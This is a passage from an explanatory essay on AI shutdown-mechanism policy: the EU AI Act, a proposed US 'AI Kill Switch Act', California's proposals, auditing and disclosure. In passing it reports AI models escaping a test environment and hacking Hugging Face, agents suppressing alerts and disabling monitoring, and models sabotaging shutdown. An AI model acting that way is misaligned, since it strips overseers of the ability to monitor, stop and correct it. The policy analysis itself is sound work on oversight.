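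The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a switch. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. But "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the duty doesn't apply to a frontier model as such. Article 14 also gives control to the organization using the system and doesn't require anyone to tell the public about the button. It was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and credit scoring.

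The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it give their safety framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The public sees much less than officials do, because companies publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk, and can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

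### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress after the July breakout would require the safeguard but leave most of the evidence confidential. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend individual accounts and shut the model down. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling a capability or switching customers to an earlier version.

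The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others through an online service, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers unless the department changed the definition.

The sponsors' press release, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower, because the department could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, but a model that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from a monitoring system also counts, even if no one is hurt.

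The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI's models were taking a test in July when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, so a company in the same position could argue that the exclusion applied. The department could reply that the test legally ended when the models escaped. The department's reading makes more sense, but the bill doesn't settle the question.

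A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its logs, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. Penalties could reach $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations. At the maximum rate, a company just above the revenue threshold would owe about a year's covered revenue after defying an order for 25 days.

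This penalty is much tougher than California's, but the bill doesn't require anyone to test the mechanism before an emergency. The department could investigate a company's shutdown capability at any time, and its rule might require drills. But it would have to conduct an audit only after an order, so the first independent test of a switch could come during an emergency. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down.

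Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages engineers to look for defects, because the company isn't fined for those it finds and fixes in time. But a company whose switch jams during an emergency could also avoid a fine by repairing it three weeks later.

The public would learn little from this. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. Users would normally hear about an order, and Congress would receive a report on it, but the bill doesn't require the company or the department to publish how long the shutdown took. Companies could still publish their own results.

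This secrecy helps address omission, since a developer that dreads publicity must include the mechanism but doesn't have to face the publicity. But for the law to earn trust as well, people have to rely on officials who have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu wanted the bill "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The U.S. Congress lists it only as introduced in the House. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

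### California's November proposals

Newsom's September order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), told officials to examine requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and having an independent organization continually verify that it works. The federal bill has no such provision. The order also asked officials to widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kinds of loss of control that companies had recently reported.

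The officials' recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use its power when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, and that developers of large systems would have to show they could shut them down.

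The recommendations also address who pays the auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. The state might therefore assign auditors instead of letting developers hire them. It would also license auditors and could revoke the licenses of those that lacked independence or expertise.

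| | SB 53 | AI Kill Switch Act | California's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires a shutdown mechanism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that it works | None required | Audit after a federal order | Demonstration and independent verification |
| What the public would learn | Company's framework, with redactions, and anonymized incident totals | Little beyond the existence of an order | Depends on standards the state has yet to write |
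| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Status | In force | Introduced in the House | Recommendations |

None of the November proposals is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Becerra intends to move quickly after taking office in January, and that Newsom wants Congress to adopt the plan or treat it as a minimum.

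Inspectors may not be ready when the law takes effect. Under Newsom's order, the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verifier. A separate scheme for registering AI auditors has a deadline of December 2027. If legislators required a working switch early in 2027, companies might have to vouch for their own mechanisms for months. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

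### What a switch signals when everyone must have one

Ruth and Daniel, the two readers in the earlier example, reacted differently to the same announcement because a voluntary switch was a clue. Both believed that 10% of AI systems were dangerous and that a switch cut a dangerous system's chance of doing harm from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose a law requires a switch on every system, and everyone obeys it. Having a switch no longer suggests that a system is dangerous, so the probability of danger stays at 10%, and the expected harm is 10% × 10% = 1%. But if people concluded from the law itself that 25% of all AI systems are dangerous, the expected harm would be 25% × 10% = 2.5%.

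| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 5% | 1.4% |
| One developer announces a switch voluntarily | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| A law requires a switch on every system | 1% | 1% |
| The same law persuades people that 25% of systems are dangerous | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The law reassures both Daniel and Ruth if it doesn't change their view of AI in general. Daniel has good reason to be reassured, because he had assumed that one dangerous system in ten lacked a switch, and now those systems have one too. But if the law is alarming enough, he ends up as worried as he would have been after a voluntary announcement. Daniel's tipping point is a belief that 14% of systems are dangerous, and Ruth's is 50%. A new law therefore more easily alarms people who already followed the subject.

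Politicians usually argue for a kill switch by describing what might happen without one, as Lieu and Newsom both did, so the debate over the law could easily push someone like Daniel past 14%. The effect may fade once the requirement becomes routine, just as few car buyers today see seat belts as a sign that a model is unusually dangerous.

Real mandates also don't cover every developer. Under the federal bill, people could infer from a compulsory switch that a system had been expensive to develop and earned a lot of money. They might take that as a sign of danger, but they could learn the same thing from the company's size. A covered developer couldn't look safer by leaving out the switch, so the bill would remove that reason to omit it.

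Requiring every company to have a shutdown mechanism doesn't distinguish good mechanisms from poor ones. One company could comply with an automatic stop and monthly drills, and another with the phone number of an engineer who might not answer. Disclosure therefore becomes more useful once mechanisms are mandatory, because it can show customers the difference. If the law also required every company to test its mechanism, customers would know that a result existed even when a company hadn't published it, and could ask why.

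### Publish the evidence or only the result?

Legislators could make companies publish their designs and test records, or make them show everything to an inspector who publishes a conclusion. With full publication, any engineer can look for flaws, and nobody has to trust an inspector. But some details would help an attacker, and in the Australian phone experiment, explaining how well the precautions worked made using a phone without them seem more dangerous.

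Confidential reports to officials avoid both problems but give the public almost no information. A confidential inspection with a published result is a better compromise. It also fits studies in which people living near chemical plants said they preferred community oversight to a description of the industry's own procedures, and American voters said they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones.

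To be useful, the published result needs to include the number of drills, the number of failures, the slowest time and the systems the auditor tested, not just "passed". If a mechanism works in all of 50 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, using the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time, an auditor would need about 300 drills without a failure.

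Experience elsewhere suggests that compulsory disclosure changes what organizations do, but not always for the better. Some American chemical plants cut their stocks of dangerous substances to avoid filing a public accident plan. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, after a huge salmonella outbreak had passed. There is therefore no good evidence that the grades reduced illness.

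Heart surgery is a more worrying example. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues concluded that doctors and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health then suffered.

An AI developer that had to publish the results of its shutdown drills could likewise choose easy ones, such as stopping a small model at a quiet time with the whole team present. An outside auditor who picks the time and the system would make this harder. The surgery case is also a reason not to publish a single score, because a company that attempts difficult tests will look worse than one that avoids them.

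### Paper compliance

Some people will trust a mechanism more because the law requires it, whether or not it works. Forecasters in Dietvorst's study liked a nearly useless override about as much as a larger one, so the public may not notice the difference either. If half the compulsory switches in the example didn't work, the expected harm would be 3%, but people who assumed they all worked would estimate it at 1% and rely on dangerous systems more than they should.

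SB 53's ban on misleading statements helps against a company that lies about its mechanism, but does little about one that truthfully publishes an empty plan. The federal bill would require companies to have a mechanism, but a company could have a poor one for years before anybody inspected it.

The state can sue a developer afterwards, as California has done with OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that on 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of making deceptive promises about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million fines. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out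 over a problem every major AI company had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

Bonta also complains that he couldn't get the evidence. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state attorney general can struggle to find out what happened inside a developer, so a law that relies on him to discover after an accident that a developer complied only on paper is a weak safeguard.

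Boone reports that Bonta supported his case partly with OpenAI's own admission in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that it should publish less. A legal duty to report such failures would reduce that temptation, because keeping quiet would break the law and competitors would have to report their failures too.

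Unannounced drills would be the most direct protection against companies complying only on paper. An auditor assigned by the state could choose a running system and time how long the company took to stop it. Stopping a popular product would disrupt its customers, possibly including hospitals, so most drills would have to use research models or a small share of the company's traffic. These are also the easiest to stop, and the auditor would have to report that along with the time.
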